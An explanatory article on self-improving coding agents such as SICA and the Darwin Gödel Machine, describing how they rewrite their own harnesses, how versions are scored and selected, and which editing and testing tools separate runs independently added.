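# Tools and utilities that self-improving coding agents convergently invented

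## Coding agents and how they edit their own code

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work. It takes a description of a fault or a missing feature, reads the relevant files, changes them and runs commands until the job looks finished. A self-improving coding agent applies the same ability to its own code. In 2025 two research groups published such agents, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). People wrote the first version of each agent, which then rewrote itself over many rounds.

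Separate runs of these systems and their successors have added much the same features: editors that change part of a file, diff-based patching, tools that find where a function is defined, test runners, selection among repeated attempts, and summaries of long histories. Most of these features also exist in hand-designed agents.

### The parts of a coding agent

A language model takes in text and returns text, so it cannot open a file or start a program itself. The program around the model does that work, and engineers call it the harness (many papers say "scaffold"). The harness holds the instructions given to the model, a set of tools, and a working loop. A tool is a function in the harness that the model can call by writing a request in a fixed format, for example to run a shell command. The harness carries out the request and adds the output to the conversation, which the model receives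 before writing its next request. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page where the research group publishes model scores, describes such a loop with one tool for shell commands and two for changing files.

One real coding task comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites, whose username check once accepted names ending in a line break. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints the human-written fix, which changes the last symbol in each of two text patterns. An agent might reach this fix as follows.

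1. The harness sends the model its instructions, the list of tools, the text of the issue and the location of the repository, the folder that holds the project's code.
2. The model requests a search for the word `UsernameValidator`. The harness runs the search and returns the path `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`.
3. The model requests the contents of that file. Both patterns in it end in a dollar sign, which in Python matches the end of a text but also the spot just before a final line break.
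4. The model requests an edit that puts `\Z`, which matches only the true end, in place of each dollar sign.
5. The model writes a few lines of Python that try a name with a line break at the end. The harness runs them, the check now rejects the name, and the model ends the loop with a closing message.

The edit in step 4 can take several forms. If the editing tool can only overwrite whole files, as in the initial SICA and DGM agents, the model must rewrite the entire file to change two symbols. This matters little for a short file, but for a file of several thousand lines it is slow and expensive, and the model can introduce a mistake in any line it retypes.

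The harness sends the whole conversation back to the model at every call. A model can process only a limited number of tokens, or word fragments, at once, and this limit is called its context window. Epoch AI points out that total token use grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, because each call repeats everything before it. A long task can therefore become expensive well before it fills the window.

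The Django issue is one of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2024. Software engineers picked the tasks from 1,699 candidates, and they come from 12 open-source Python repositories. The agent's code is graded with tests that the agent never receives. Some tests fail on the old code and pass once the fault is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix, so they catch damage elsewhere in the project. An agent gets credit for a task only if every test passes.

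### Self-modification with fixed weights

One way to improve an agent is to train its model further, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. SICA and DGM leave the weights alone. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, give a notation that makes the difference plain. They write an agent at time $t$ as a pair,

$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t),$$

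where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights and $\Sigma_t$ for the harness, made up of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. In the kind of improvement that matters here $\Sigma_t$ changes while $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t$.

A coding agent can modify its own harness because the harness is a folder of Python files, which the agent is built to edit. Researchers can point the agent at its own repository, have it add a feature, and start the changed copy as a new agent. Each such change is a self-modification, and the chain of self-modifications from the human-written initial agent to a later agent is the later agent's lineage. The later agent runs the same model, but the model has different tools and receives different text.

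In the earlier Automated Design of Agentic Systems (2024), a fixed agent designed and revised other agents, so its discoveries did not make it a better designer. When an agent revises itself instead, researchers hope that gains will compound, because an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at modifying itself. Both projects assume that benchmark scores are a good guide to how well an agent can modify itself, but the paper on a later system disputes this.

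### How SICA chooses and scores its versions

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a short loop. The current agent works through a set of benchmarks, and the system stores its results in an archive of all versions so far and their scores. The best version in the archive then looks through the archive, chooses an improvement and writes it into its own code, which can take about an hour. The edited copy works through the benchmarks, and the loop repeats.

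"Best" here means the highest utility, a number that combines correctness with cost and speed:

$$U = 0.5\,p_{\text{score}} + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{p_{\text{cost}}}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{p_{\text{time}}}{300}\right)\right)$$

The score runs from 0 to 1, the cost is in US dollars, and the time is in seconds. The system cancels any attempt that reaches 300 seconds and halves that attempt's utility.

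Under this formula, an agent that solves a problem in 120 seconds for 2 dollars scores 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.85. If it fails in the same time and at the same cost, it still scores 0.35. If it writes a correct fix for 2 dollars but runs into the time limit, it scores half of 0.5 + 0.2 + 0, which is also 0.35. A correct solution that times out therefore scores no higher than a quick failure, and a self-modification that only speeds up editing can raise the utility considerably.

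Robeyns and colleagues measured each version on four benchmarks. One was a fixed random selection of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Another consisted of 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, which resemble the puzzles of programming contests. The remaining two they made for the project out of real repositories:

- In the file-editing benchmark, the agent receives a project as it stood at one saved version and must make a file match its content in the next. The score measures how close the result comes to the target.
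- In the symbol-location benchmark, the agent receives a place in the code that uses some name, such as a function or a class, and must report the file, line and column where the code defines it. Scores here stayed low partly because of the data, since some of the names belonged to outside libraries that nobody had installed.

Scores on these two benchmarks depend directly on how well an agent edits and searches, so it is unsurprising that SICA later wrote tools for both tasks.

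The main run lasted 15 iterations and cost about 7,000 dollars in model fees. Most of the system used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one component used OpenAI's o3-mini for hard reasoning. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the ideas an agent tried first strongly influenced the ones it tried later, and that a poor early idea, such as a fixation on caching open files, tended to worsen what followed.

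### How DGM grows its archive

DGM is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can supply such proofs for a practical harness. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with test scores and borrows the idea of maintaining many lineages from evolution. DGM can branch from almost any version in its archive, while SICA always builds on the best one.

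Each iteration begins with the choice of a parent, the agent that will modify itself. Let $\alpha_i$ be the share of benchmark tasks that agent $i$ solves, and $n_i$ the number of its children that can still edit code. The probability of choosing agent $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{s_i h_i}{\sum_j s_j h_j}, \qquad s_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}}, \qquad h_i = \frac{1}{1+n_i}.$$

The term $s_i$ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply around a score of 50%, and $h_i$ is a bonus for agents with few children. For example, an archive might contain four agents: the initial agent, its one child P, and P's two children Q and R.

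| Agent | Score | Working children | $s_i$ | $h_i$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 20% | 1 | 0.047 | 0.50 | 4% |
| P | 50% | 2 | 0.500 | 0.33 | 29% |
| Q | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 1.00 | 46% |
| R | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 1.00 | 21% |

Q performs worse than P but is more likely to be chosen as a parent, because no modifications of it have been tried yet. The initial agent still has a small chance of being chosen, and only agents with a perfect score are excluded.

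Zhang and colleagues tested whether this matters by running a greedy version that always picks the top scorer, much as SICA does. It reached 39.7% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 50.0% for the full system. Two ancestors of the best agent on that benchmark scored below their own parents, and a greedy rule would probably have abandoned the lineage there.

Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses one of the parent's failures. It receives the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed: the log of the attempt, the issue, the patch the parent produced, and the hidden tests with their results. o1 is instructed to propose one improvement that would help on any repository, and it writes the proposal as a GitHub issue. The parent then works on that issue as it would on any other, except that the repository contains its own code.

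Showing o1 the hidden tests could lead it to propose changes that put answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and modifications by hand and found no sign of this. Polyglot provides better evidence because it was not used in the SWE-bench run, and stored answers to SWE-bench's Python issues would not help on it. The best agent from that run solved 28.9% of Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the initial agent.

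Testing every new agent on hundreds of tasks would cost too much, so evaluation happens in stages. On SWE-bench Verified, a new agent first attempts 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive is tested on a total of 200. The first 60 tasks all come from two repositories, Django and the documentation generator Sphinx, so most agents' scores reflect a fairly narrow sample. The stages are smaller on Polyglot, where agents attempt 10 tasks, then 50 if they solve more than 40% of the 10.

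Agents that fail to run, or that have lost the ability to edit code, never enter the archive. In the SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of the generated agents kept basic editing ability. That run produced 80 agents over about two weeks, at an estimated cost of $22,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the self-modifications for both benchmarks and solved the SWE-bench tasks, while o3-mini solved the Polyglot tasks. The agents could rewrite their tools and working loop, but not the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

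### Later systems

The next major system replaced that rule. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, because a mediocre agent may start a stronger lineage than a high scorer. The system, HGM, therefore rates a possible parent by the number of tasks that it and all its descendants passed, divided by the number they attempted. It also separates the decision to create a new agent from the decision to test an existing one further, so that an agent that fails its first few tasks does not keep using up the testing budget.

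*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), by Changzhi Liu and colleagues, continues the series with a method called comparative evolution. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the approach to harnesses that evolve to suit a particular task.

### The scores and the standing of the benchmarks

SICA rose from 17% to 53% on its 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks by iteration 14, then fell to 51% at iteration 15. On LiveCodeBench, where a model needs less help from its harness, it rose only from 65% to 71%. DGM rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on its subset of SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. HGM later reached 56.67% on SWE-bench Verified with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The systems can't be ranked by these scores because their tasks, models and time limits all differed.

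Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. Paul Gauthier assembled it to test Aider, a coding tool he develops. The exercises mostly involve writing a solution from scratch in a single file, so they require less searching and less editing across files than SWE-bench tasks. On Aider's public leaderboard, a model gets the test results once and can try again. Zhang and colleagues did not allow this, so their figures are lower than leaderboard figures for comparable ability. They chose Polyglot partly because it is less well known than SWE-bench and therefore less likely to have been in the models' training data.

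SWE-bench Verified has lost much of its reputation since these experiments. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. The best results had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve reliably and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function by a name that the issue never mentions, so a correct fix fails unless the model guesses the name. Even if every other task were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. Epoch AI, which had earlier put the error rate at 5 to 10%, now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though it continues to maintain its own version.

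OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the Django username fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identifier.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review patches that had passed the tests, and reported that many would still not be accepted into the projects. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every published leaderboard should come with a record of audits and leakage checks. OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the advice in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken.

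In self-improvement runs, these faults cast more doubt on the scores themselves than on how much they improve. The initial agent and its descendants attempt the same tasks, usually with the same model, so a faulty test lowers both scores and a memorised fix can raise both.

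## What counts as a convergent invention

A self-improvement run produces a lot of code. Some of it is trivial, and some only rearranges what people had already written. A feature counts as a convergent invention if it passes three tests:

1. The initial agent's working loop did not include it.
2. The agent wrote it.
3. Separate runs arrived at it.

The first test is harder to apply than it looks because the initial agents of both SICA and DGM could run any shell command. A model with a shell can already change one line of a file with `sed`, search a project with `grep` or start the tests. On a strict reading, almost nothing the agents added was new, since many of the inventions are ready-made versions of things the model could already do by hand. It is more useful to call a feature absent if the harness had no tool or fixed step for it, so that the model had to improvise it in each task.

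### What the initial agents contained

DGM's initial agent had two tools. One ran shell commands, and its description included a `sed` command for printing lines 10 to 25 of a file. The other was an editor with three commands: `view` displayed a whole file or listed a folder, `create` made a new file, and `edit` overwrote an existing one. The agent's main function, `forward`, put the issue, the repository's location and some notes on testing into a single prompt and started one conversation with the model. The attempt ended when that conversation did. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the agent simple so that any improvement would be easy to see.

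Robeyns and colleagues gave SICA much more to start with, including tools to open, close and overwrite files, run shell commands, do arithmetic, submit an answer and summarise the results of earlier versions. Opening a file added its contents to the model's context. The agent could also start sub-agents for coding, general problem-solving and hard reasoning, each a separate conversation with its own instructions. An overseer, another model running alongside, reviewed progress every 30 seconds by default. It could send a message to an agent that had strayed from its task, or cancel one that was stuck in a loop.

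SICA's coding sub-agent already had instructions to make minimal edits and run a test at the end, but its only editing tool overwrote whole files.

### Parts already present in DGM's code

A harness can also contain code that its working loop never uses, and DGM's did. The diffs that Zhang and colleagues published for their best agents show this. A diff records the lines a change removes and adds, plus a few unchanged lines around them, and those unchanged lines show what was there before.

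Zhang and colleagues' public code repository lists `coding_agent.py` as the main file of the initial agent. In the first diff of the SWE-bench lineage, an unchanged line of that file imports the functions `score_tie_breaker` and `get_report_score`, neither of which the initial `forward` function used.

A later self-modification used them. It made the agent collect up to three candidate patches, run regression tests on each (tests that check whether existing behaviour still works) and choose one to submit. The new code calls `get_regression_tests`, `run_regression_tests`, `get_report_score`, `score_tie_breaker` and `apply_patch`, but no diff in the lineage defines any of these. The record also has no gap where the agent might have added them to the main file, `coding_agent.py`. Each diff carries an identifier for the file before and after the change, and across the three changes to this file,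 the identifier after one change matches the identifier before the next.

The agent wrote the loop that collects the candidates, a check that rejects empty patches and patches that touch only test files, and later a rule that calls the tie-breaker only when several candidates share the best test score. But the starting code already included the means to run the tests, score the results and compare the patches. Zhang and colleagues list using a second model to select the best solution as one of DGM's improvements, but the agent largely assembled it from existing parts.

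The parts were also fairly easy to find. o1, which proposed each change, had a guide to the agent's folders, including the one for utility functions. It was also told to check how helper functions worked before using them.

The Polyglot run started from slightly different code. Its main file listed test commands for each programming language and imported functions for resetting a repository and applying a patch. The agent itself wrote a `run_tests` method, code to extract passes and failures from the output, and a rule for choosing the best attempt. Both runs used tests to choose among attempts, but the Polyglot run is much better evidence of invention.

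DGM's starting code on SWE-bench recognised the error that occurs when a conversation exceeds the model's context window, but did nothing about it. The agent later added code that summarises the older messages and tries again. This still counts as an addition, since the starting code had only an empty branch for handling the error.

People can supply an agent with ideas as well as code. The description of DGM's initial editor listed partial edits and partial viewing as unsupported, and the agents later added both. For the Polyglot run, the instructions to o1 included a formatting warning that used a parameter called `edit_line_ranges` as its example. Partial editing still passes the second test because no person wrote the code, but these hints made the idea easy to think of.

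The second test also depends on what counts as "the agent." In DGM, one model proposed each feature and another implemented it, but both steps ran without human intervention, so it seems fair to credit the system as a whole.

### The same function and the same interface

Two agents can each add a tool for editing part of a file. These tools share a function, but their interfaces, the commands and parameters the model has to use, can be quite different.

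Zhang and colleagues give an example from within one run. Agents 6 and 24 of the SWE-bench archive both received a proposal for finer-grained editing. Agent 6 kept the `edit` command and added parameters called `edit_type` and `edit_actions`. Agent 24 replaced the command with `str_replace`, which swaps one exact piece of text for another. Agent 6 scored 23.3% and agent 24 scored 40.5%, although the two may also have differed in what they inherited. (The appendix seems to print the two proposals under each other's headings, since the one given for agent 6 describes `str_replace`.)

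The match between DGM's best agents on SWE-bench and Polyglot is much closer. Both added a `str_replace` command that takes `old_str` and `new_str` and makes an edit only if the old text occurs exactly once. Both also gave `view` an optional `view_range` parameter. SICA's partial editors have other names, such as `SmartEditor` and `diff_patch_edit`, and they choose among several editing methods.

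A shared function may reflect a shared need, since any agent that has to retype a long file to change one line has a reason to build a partial editor. But that need doesn't explain why the agents would choose the same name, `old_str`. Identical names suggest that the model was reproducing an editor from its training data, perhaps prompted by the `view` and `create` commands that both DGM runs started with.

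### Group-Evolving Agents and the independence of runs

The third test requires separate runs because agents in the same archive often share an ancestor. If two of them have the same tool, both may have inherited it from that ancestor, in which case it was invented only once.

A later system makes this problem sharper by letting agents copy from one another across lineages. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, argue that DGM wastes much of what it discovers, because a good tool found on one branch of the family tree cannot reach another. Their system, GEA, therefore modifies agents in groups, which contained two agents each in the experiments. It chooses the parents by the score

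$$\text{score}(i) = \alpha_i \sqrt{\text{nov}(i)},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the agent's success rate and $\text{nov}(i)$ is its novelty. To measure novelty, the system compares which tasks the agents solve. The distance between two agents is 0 if they solve exactly the same tasks and 1 if they have no solved task in common, and an agent's novelty is its average distance from its four nearest neighbours. An agent with a success rate of 50% and a novelty of 0.04 scores 0.10. One with 40% and a novelty of 0.09 scores 0.12, so the system prefers the weaker but more unusual agent.

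Both parents then put their past self-modifications and the record of a failed task into a common pool. o1 reads the whole pool and writes directions for each agent, which each agent follows to change its own code. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the changes in the early iterations and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the later ones.

GEA rose from 20.0% to 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Weng and colleagues also ran a baseline modelled on DGM, with the same models and number of agents, and it reached 56.7%. On Polyglot, GEA scored 88.3% and the baseline 68.3%. The SWE-bench comparison may not be quite even, because the baseline may have been tested on fewer tasks. A single test on all 500 tasks gives a score in steps of 0.2 points, so it cannot produce 56.7%, but 34 correct out of 60 does.

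The changes behind GEA's three best agents on SWE-bench Verified are known mainly by short names. The table shows the gain Weng and colleagues report for each change, in percentage points. Where a cell has several figures, they are for successive versions.

| Change | Best agent | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| `docutils_debug` | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Modified core agent logic | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Updated tests logic | 22 | 22 | 22 |
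| `snippet_extract` tool | 10 | 10 | – |
| Updated edit tools | 1, 5, 2 | 7 | – |
| Bash tools | – | 1 | – |
| Multi-file tools | – | – | 1, 7 |

The best agent's gains add up to 60 points, but its score rose by only 51, so some of the gains were probably measured on smaller samples of tasks. The first item looks like a product of the benchmark, because docutils is the text-processing library that Sphinx is built on, and Sphinx supplies a large share of the tasks in the smaller samples.

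All three agents have the first three changes, with identical gains. Common descent or copying would produce this pattern, so each change should not be counted as three inventions. Copying clearly happens in this system. When Weng and colleagues planted bugs in one agent's harness, GEA repaired it in an average of 1.4 iterations with a healthy agent in the group, while the baseline took 5 without such help. A GEA run therefore counts as one case, however many of its agents share a tool.

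The comparison between GEA and the baseline is more informative, because those two runs exchanged nothing. Weng and colleagues picked out nine tool functions that drove the improvement. GEA's best agent had eight of them and the baseline's best agent had five. The four that the baseline's best agent lacked had all appeared elsewhere in the baseline's archive, on branches that did not lead to that agent. The two runs' archives therefore overlapped considerably more than their best agents did.

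### Features by run

The next table applies these distinctions to SICA, the two DGM runs and GEA's SWE-bench run. "Supplied" means that the initial agent's working loop already had the feature. "Supplied but unused" means that the starting code contained the feature but the loop did not use it. A dash means that the published changes don't include the feature. GEA's column is tentative because Weng and colleagues do not list the initial agent's tools, and a name like "updated tests logic" could refer to several things.

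| Feature | SICA | DGM on SWE-bench | DGM on Polyglot | GEA on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell and whole-file overwriting | supplied | supplied | supplied | unclear |
| Editing part of a file | added | added | added | unclear |
| Viewing or extracting part of a file | added | added | added | added |
| Applying a diff | added | supplied but unused | supplied but unused | – |
| Locating a symbol's definition | added | – | – | – |
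| Running tests as a fixed step | – | supplied but unused | added | unclear |
| Several attempts at a task | – | added | added | unclear |
| Choosing among candidate patches | – | supplied but unused | added | unclear |
| Rejecting empty or test-only patches | – | added | – | – |
| Sub-agents with their own context | supplied | – | – | – |
| Summarising a long history | – | added | – | – |

Partial editing is the strongest candidate for a convergent invention. Systems from two research groups added it in three runs, starting from quite different initial agents. Partial viewing is nearly as strong a candidate, but SICA's version is a search tool that extracts and summarises relevant code, and the only evidence for GEA's version is the tool's name, `snippet_extract`.

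Making several attempts at a task is a weaker case of convergent invention, since both clear examples come from DGM runs. Those runs shared the same designers, much of their starting code and the model that wrote the changes. SICA never added the feature. Robeyns and colleagues list 14 changes that SICA made to itself, ten for editing and four for finding code. SICA's utility formula also penalised time and cost, which would have counted against trying a task three times.

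Symbol location and history summaries were each added in only one run, so on this evidence neither passes the third test. SICA had less need of a summariser, which may be why it didn't add one. When a sub-agent finished, the harness discarded its working context and kept only the result, which already kept the main conversation short. These sub-agents were supplied to SICA, so they cannot count as a second invention of a summariser.

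Two of SICA's entries are open to dispute. Its initial agent already used diffs to show the model what had changed in an open file, periodically merging them into the full text. The table lists diffs as "added" because the agent later wrote tools that take a diff as input and apply it, which is a different use of the same format.

Symbol location is less certain. In one of Robeyns and colleagues' example runs, an agent calls a tool named `start_lsp_server`. A language server is a background program that can report, among other things, where a name is defined in code. The tool appears in neither their description of the initial agent nor the list of 14 changes. If it was there from the start, the symbol locator that SICA wrote at iteration 9 was an alternative to something it already had.

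The dashes for DGM are also uncertain, because the published diffs cover only the changes that led to the best agent of each run. The abandoned branches in the GEA baseline suggest that a DGM archive can contain useful tools that its best agent lacks. The table may therefore understate how often separate runs arrived at the same feature. Zhang and colleagues ran DGM three times on Polyglot and got similar scores, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but this does not show that the runs built similar tools.

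## Viewing and replacing part of a file

A rough calculation shows how much an agent saves by changing part of a file instead of overwriting all of it. Suppose an agent needs to fix a few lines in a 1,000-line file, with about 10 tokens per line. The model costs $15 per million output tokens and writes 75 tokens a second. A targeted replacement takes 150 tokens, half for the old text and half for the new. These assumptions are realistic.

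| | Overwriting the file | Replacing one passage |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 10,000 tokens | 150 tokens |
| Cost | 15 cents | 0.2 cents |
| Time | 133 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Lines the model writes into the file | 1,000 | about 7 |

The extra 131 seconds alone would lower that task's utility by about 0.11 under SICA's formula. The rewritten file also stays in the conversation, so its 10,000 tokens add 200,000 input tokens over 20 more calls. At $3 per million tokens, that adds 60 cents, compared with about 1 cent for the replacement. Discounts for repeated input would reduce both amounts.

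Then there is the risk to the rest of the file. If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of miscopying any given line, the chance of at least one unintended change somewhere in the file is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1000}\approx 9.5\%.$$

For the seven-line replacement, it is 0.07%. A slip in an unrelated function is also hard to notice because the agent has no reason to look there.

Overwriting the whole file takes less text than replacing part of it when a change affects more than about half of the lines, because a replacement has to include both the old and the new text. Most bug fixes change far fewer lines.

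### Viewing by line range

In DGM's SWE-bench lineage, the agent first improved the editor's `view` command. It added an optional parameter, `view_range`, which takes a first and a last line number. A request for `[400, 440]` returns those 41 lines, or roughly 400 tokens instead of 10,000. An end value of -1 extends the range to the end of the file. The tool rejects a start below 1, an end that comes before the start, and any range for a folder.

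The new parameter is a little more convenient than `sed` because its output includes line numbers, counted from the top of the file. One of the tests the agent wrote for this views lines 2 to 4 of a five-line file and checks that the numbering starts at 2.

A line range only helps when the model has already located the relevant lines. In *SWE-Edit* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), the main model instead sends a file name and a question to a smaller model, which returns only the relevant code. On SWE-bench Verified, with GPT-5 as the main model, the smaller model passed on 39.7% of the content on average. Total cost fell by 7.7%, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed, going from 69.9% to 70.3%.

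### Replacing an exact piece of text

The next change to the editor replaced the `edit` command with `str_replace`, which substitutes the new text (`new_str`) for the old text (`old_str`) only if the old text occurs exactly once in the file.

The Django username fix is a good test of this rule, because the two faulty patterns are on identical lines:

```python
class ASCIIUsernameValidator(validators.RegexValidator):
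    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
    ...

class UnicodeUsernameValidator(validators.RegexValidator):
    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
    ...
```

An agent might need three tries to make the first of the two changes.

1. The model gives only the `regex` line as the old text. The tool finds two matches, returns an error that includes the number, and leaves the file alone.
2. The model adds the line `class ASCIIUsernameValidator(...)` above it, which makes the passage unique, but types the pattern in double quotes. The tool finds no match and returns a different error. The file is still unchanged.
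3. The model copies both lines exactly. The tool finds one match and writes the new text, with `\Z` in place of the dollar sign.

The model then makes a similar call for the second class.

The rule turns two kinds of mistake into harmless errors. If the model reproduces the code incorrectly, or if the file has changed since the model last viewed it, the old text usually won't match. If the old text matches several places, the tool returns an error instead of picking one. An editor that works by line number lacks this protection, because an outdated line number still points to some line. The tool doesn't check whether the code in `new_str` is correct.

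Making the same change in many places takes a separate call for each one, so renaming a variable that occurs 30 times takes 30 calls unless the model uses the shell. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a harness that keeps the rule of a single exact match but adds an option to replace every occurrence. DGM's version had no such option. It also couldn't overwrite an existing file, because `create` fails if the path already exists, so an agent had to use the shell to rewrite a whole file.

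### How often string replacement fails

The success rate depends heavily on the model. Zhang, Pei and colleagues measured the share of edits that went through without a formatting error when models used a standard string-replacement tool:

| Model | Successful edits |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 82.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 75.6% |

GPT-5 averaged 2.86 edits per task and had about one failed edit for every five tasks. One in four of Kimi K2's edits failed. The GPT-5 figure comes from all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the other models' figures from the first 100, so small differences between models mean little.

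Some failures come from the format itself. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) reports a test using edits taken from known correct changes, so no model could mistype anything. On one set of 97 changes, 11 replacements still failed, all because the text to be replaced occurred in more than one place. A model can usually fix this by including more of the surrounding lines, which takes more tokens and another call.

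Other failures come from small differences in spacing or line endings. In *Complementary RL* (2026), a system distilled this advice from its own SWE-bench runs: view the exact lines before replacing them, and if the tool finds no match, compare the two texts for subtle differences.

The harness can also accept inexact matches. The one in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) tries nine ways of matching the old text, starting with an exact match. Later ones ignore trailing spaces or indentation. One looks only for the first and last lines of the passage and, if several places qualify, accepts a middle section with a similarity score as low as 0.3. This should reduce refused edits, but it gives up some of the protection of an exact match.

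Failed edits seem to raise costs more than they reduce accuracy. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) describes an agent that edits code by its structure, for example by naming the function to change. Without that tool, GPT-5-mini had to use string replacement, and its accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points while its costs rose by 38.7%. The paper attributes the increase to failed matches and to repairs of code that an edit had broken.

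### Inserting and undoing in the Polyglot run

The DGM run on Polyglot added line-range viewing and string replacement in a single self-modification, along with `insert` and `undo_edit` commands. It also kept the old `edit` command, which overwrites the whole file. That makes sense for Polyglot's exercises, which are short enough to rewrite in full.

The viewing command rejects a range that runs past the end of the file, whereas the SWE-bench version stops at the last line. The viewing command also gives no special meaning to -1. Python interprets that value as "stop before the last line", so a model that followed the SWE-bench convention would miss the last line without warning.

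`undo_edit` restores the most recent saved copy of a file. The tool saves a copy of the file's full text before each of its own writes, but not before changes made through the shell. If an agent edits a file with the tool and then changes it again with `sed`, one undo removes both changes.

`insert` takes a line number and some text. At first it put the text before the numbered line, so text inserted at line 3 became the new line 3. A later self-modification made it put the text after that line. The agent didn't update the parameter's description, "line number where to insert text", so a model couldn't tell from it which behaviour to expect. The tool also still rejected line 0, so `insert` could no longer add anything above the first line of a file, where imports often go. The model would have to use `str_replace` on the first line instead.

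Some newer harnesses still have an undo command. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes an editing tool for xAI's models with two commands, `str_replace` and `undo_edit`. The matching file viewer accepts a range under several parameter names because Grok-4.20 doesn't always use the same one.

### Agents 6 and 24

In the SWE-bench run, agent 6 scored 23.3% with its version of a partial editor, while agent 24, which introduced `str_replace`, scored 40.5%. Zhang and colleagues cite this as evidence that agents with the same goal can get very different results depending on how they implement it.

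Their appendix prints the code for both, and the code for agent 24 is identical to the string-replacement change in the best agent's lineage. The headings of the two proposals appear to be swapped, so the code is a more reliable way to tell which agent received which.

On that reading, agent 6 received the more ambitious proposal, which was to allow edits by line or by token (here, any fragment of text) and to check that the code around each edit remained intact. The agent built all of this into the existing `edit` command. The model could set `edit_type` to `file`, `line` or `token`, and list the changes it wanted in `edit_actions`. Overwriting the whole file remained the default.

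The line edits mostly work as intended. The tool applies them from the bottom of the file up, so an insertion doesn't shift the line numbers of the remaining edits. However, the tool drops the line break at the end of the file, which adds an unrelated change to the patch.

The token edits have more serious faults:

- A token edit replaces every occurrence of the old text, including those inside longer words. An agent that renames `id` to `user_id` also turns `width` into `wuser_idth`.
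- If the old text doesn't occur at all, the tool changes nothing but still reports success. The model may then move on in the belief that it has fixed the bug.
- The `insert` action does exactly the same thing as `replace`, so it deletes the text that the model wanted to add to.

Agent 6 wrote tests for its editor, but they could not reveal the first fault because each piece of text they replaced occurred only once in the sample file.

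The context check is also flawed, because it doesn't examine the code around the edit. It compares the old and new versions of the whole file, and rejects the edit if they are less than 30% similar or if the number of lines has changed by more than half. It also requires the first three lines of the two versions to be at least 70% similar, and likewise the last three. If the agent appends a new function to the end of a file, the last three lines change, and the tool can reject a good edit. Adding several imports at the top can cause the same problem. But an edit that ruins a function in the middle of a long file passes easily.

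The tool doesn't apply this check when an agent overwrites the whole file, so a failed edit pushes the agent towards overwriting, which is the riskiest method.

These faults make it plausible that agent 6's editor helped little, but the 17-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of the difference between the two editors, because the agents had different starting points. The file identifiers in the diffs show that agent 24 built on the version that already had `view_range`, while agent 6 built on the original editor. If the published changes are in chronological order, agent 24 had also inherited an earlier change that made it retry after producing an empty patch or one that changed only tests.

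The two scores almost certainly also come from different sets of tasks. A score of 23.3% fits 14 out of 60 tasks but isn't possible with 200, while 40.5% fits 81 out of 200 but isn't possible with 60. Sphinx supplies 25 of the first 60 tasks but none of the other 140, which come from Django and the astronomy library astropy.

The larger sample doesn't explain the gap, though. Agent 24 must have solved at least 25 of 60 tasks to pass the 40% threshold for the larger test, while agent 6 solved 14 of the same 60. That difference is probably too large to be luck, although Zhang and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration after the run, which makes a large difference more likely. The inherited features are a bigger problem. A fair comparison would give each editor to the same parent and test both agents on the same tasks.

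### SWE-agent's viewer and editor

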